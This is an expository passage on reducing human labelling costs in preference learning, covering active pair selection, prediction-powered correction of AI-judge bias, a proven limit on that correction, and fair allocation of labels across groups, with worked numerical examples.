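The new rule can need far fewer labels when most pairs are easy. One constructed case has $d$ unrelated kinds of comparison, all with a clear winner except one, which has a small reward gap of $\varepsilon$. A rule designed only to reduce uncertainty needs labels in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, because it spreads them equally across all kinds. The new rule needs roughly $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 kinds and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

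The rule produced more accurate reward models on HH-RLHF than five alternatives, including random choice. Zhao and Jun trained only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, and they leave open how the improvement would affect a finished assistant. Their theory also assumes that each pair has a right answer worth finding. If two responses are almost equally good, the rule may use many labels on a choice that users barely care about.

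Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted the Swiss tournament system from chess, in which each round matches players with similar results so far. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, favours pairs with a high $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first item wins. The value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a 90–10 one. In simulations with 100 items, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with the Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

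These simulations ranked random numbers and involved no people or language models. One hundred items make only 4,950 pairs, so random pairing had to repeat each pair three or four times. A preference dataset normally has many thousands of prompts but only a few responses to each, so a tournament would have little to rank. Even with Swiss InfoGain, ranking 100 responses to a single prompt could cost up to $6,250 at $2.50 per comparison.

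### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A developer can also use human labels to measure an AI judge's error and correct for it. Suppose a company wants to know how often people prefer its new model to the old one. An AI judge compares 100,000 pairs of responses and prefers the new model in 62% of them. People and the judge then both label another 500 pairs, chosen at random. People prefer the new model in 55% of these and the judge in 61%, so the judge's figure is 6 points too high. The corrected estimate for the new model is 62 − 6 = 56%.

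Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If $a$ is the judge's choice and $h$ the person's, with 1 for the new model and 0 for the old, the estimate from $N$ AI labels and $n$ human ones is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - a_j).$$

The judge's average bias appears in both sums and cancels. Random error remains, mostly from the small human sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how much the AI labels can reduce it. If the judge's choices have little correlation with people's, this estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. The remedy is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. With the best weight and unlimited AI labels, the variance is

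$$\frac{\text{variance of human labels}}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's choices and people's. The $n$ human labels are then worth as much as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ would be without the judge.

| Correlation (ρ) | Agreement rate | Each human label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.10 labels |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.33 labels |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1.96 labels |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5.26 labels |

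The agreement rates apply when both models win equally often and the judge errs equally in each direction. At 65% agreement, roughly what AlpacaFarm found for its judges, even unlimited AI labels add only about 10% to the value of the human sample.

Better judges won't necessarily raise this much, because human choices are noisy too. If each rater is right about 84% of the time, even a perfect judge would match their labels only 84% of the time. Each human label would then be worth about 1.85.

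The correction can also use human preferences between AI answers, but it always needs some true values too. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a content moderator who has two AI risk scores for the same post. The moderator can quickly say which score looks closer to the truth, or investigate and establish the true risk at a higher cost. If the scores are 4 and 5 and the true value is 2, the quick answer is 4, which doesn't reveal that both scores are too high. Preferences are worth adding only if they give enough information for their cost.

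### The limit of two

Dorner and colleagues prove that if an AI judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting those verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels it uses.

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge marks 90% of answers correctly, then in 100 answers, ten are wrong and the judge makes ten mistakes. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also marks ten right ones as wrong. Only half of the 20 answers it marks as wrong are wrong, so its verdict is weak evidence of an error. In this best case, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones is 0.67, and a human label used with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 human labels used without them. If the judge marks only 80% of answers correctly, a human label is worth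 at most 1.35.

The proof covers yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or better than another model's, and assumes that the human labels come from a random sample. A slightly weaker limit holds if the judge gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Dorner and colleagues rarely found a saving of more than half, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

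Ranking models without human labels can put them in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, an automatic judge's answers serve as the key, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where each correct answer is marked as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score. Even a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can shift a model's score by 10 points in either direction.

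For evaluation, this limits the saving to a fairly small sum. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,070 human labels, which cost about $2,700 at $2.50 each. Halving the number of labels saves about $1,350, so a company can often afford to have people label the whole test.

The limit concerns the precision of a single average, so it does not directly apply to training. A reward model learns a pattern that it can apply to pairs nobody has labelled. A developer can also choose which pairs to label instead of sampling at random, and may accept some bias if the trained assistant still improves. The proof therefore neither rules out savings of ten times or more in training nor makes them more likely.

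### Whose preferences get the labels

The methods above give a gain in accuracy the same weight whoever benefits. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) shows that choosing labels to maximise the average gain can leave one group badly served, even when the budget could have met every group's needs.

Suppose an AI judge predicts the preferences of two equally large groups, with an average squared error of 0.30 for group A and 0.25 for group B. A human label removes the error on one comparison, and the budget covers half of all comparisons. Labelling only group A's comparisons reduces the average error most, leaving 0 for A and 0.25 for B, an average of 0.125. Splitting the labels evenly leaves 0.15 for A and 0.125 for B, an average of 0.1375. Selecting comparisons by average gain therefore leaves group B without any labels in order to lower the average error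 by about 0.01.

Ding and colleagues instead value each label by its expected gain in accuracy (one minus the squared error), multiplied by two factors. One is a fixed weight for people the application should serve first. The other grows as the current accuracy for that person falls. With one of their settings, a gain for someone at 75% accuracy counts about twice as much as the same gain for someone at 90%.

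The method was tested on synthetic people, each with a written profile and a set of preferences. A small Qwen model predicted the preferences, and the method replaced 20% of those predictions with true labels. DPO on this mixture achieved 75–86% of the average improvement from using true labels for every comparison. BAL-PM, an earlier method that ignores who benefits, achieved 50–59%.

When the researchers gave one group priority by doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, without the factor for low accuracy, that tenth received more than a third of the labels. The accuracy of its labels rose by 9 to 10 points, but average accuracy fell both across everyone and for the worst-served tenth. Most of this difference disappeared in training. In the two datasets where the researchers compared four settings, the trained models differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure,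 while the method's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points.

Thirteen people also ranked some of the trained models' replies by how well they suited the profiles. On average, they ranked the model trained with 20% of the true labels about as high as the one trained with all of them, but they put the second model first more often (38% compared with 27%). The raters were judging what an imaginary person would like, so their rankings don't show that real members of a group would be satisfied.

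The method also relies on other language models to estimate where the small model is wrong. If those models make the same mistakes about a group's preferences, the estimated error will be low and few human labels will go to that group. This is a realistic risk, since nearly all of the 21 models in the research behind Community Alignment leaned toward the same values.
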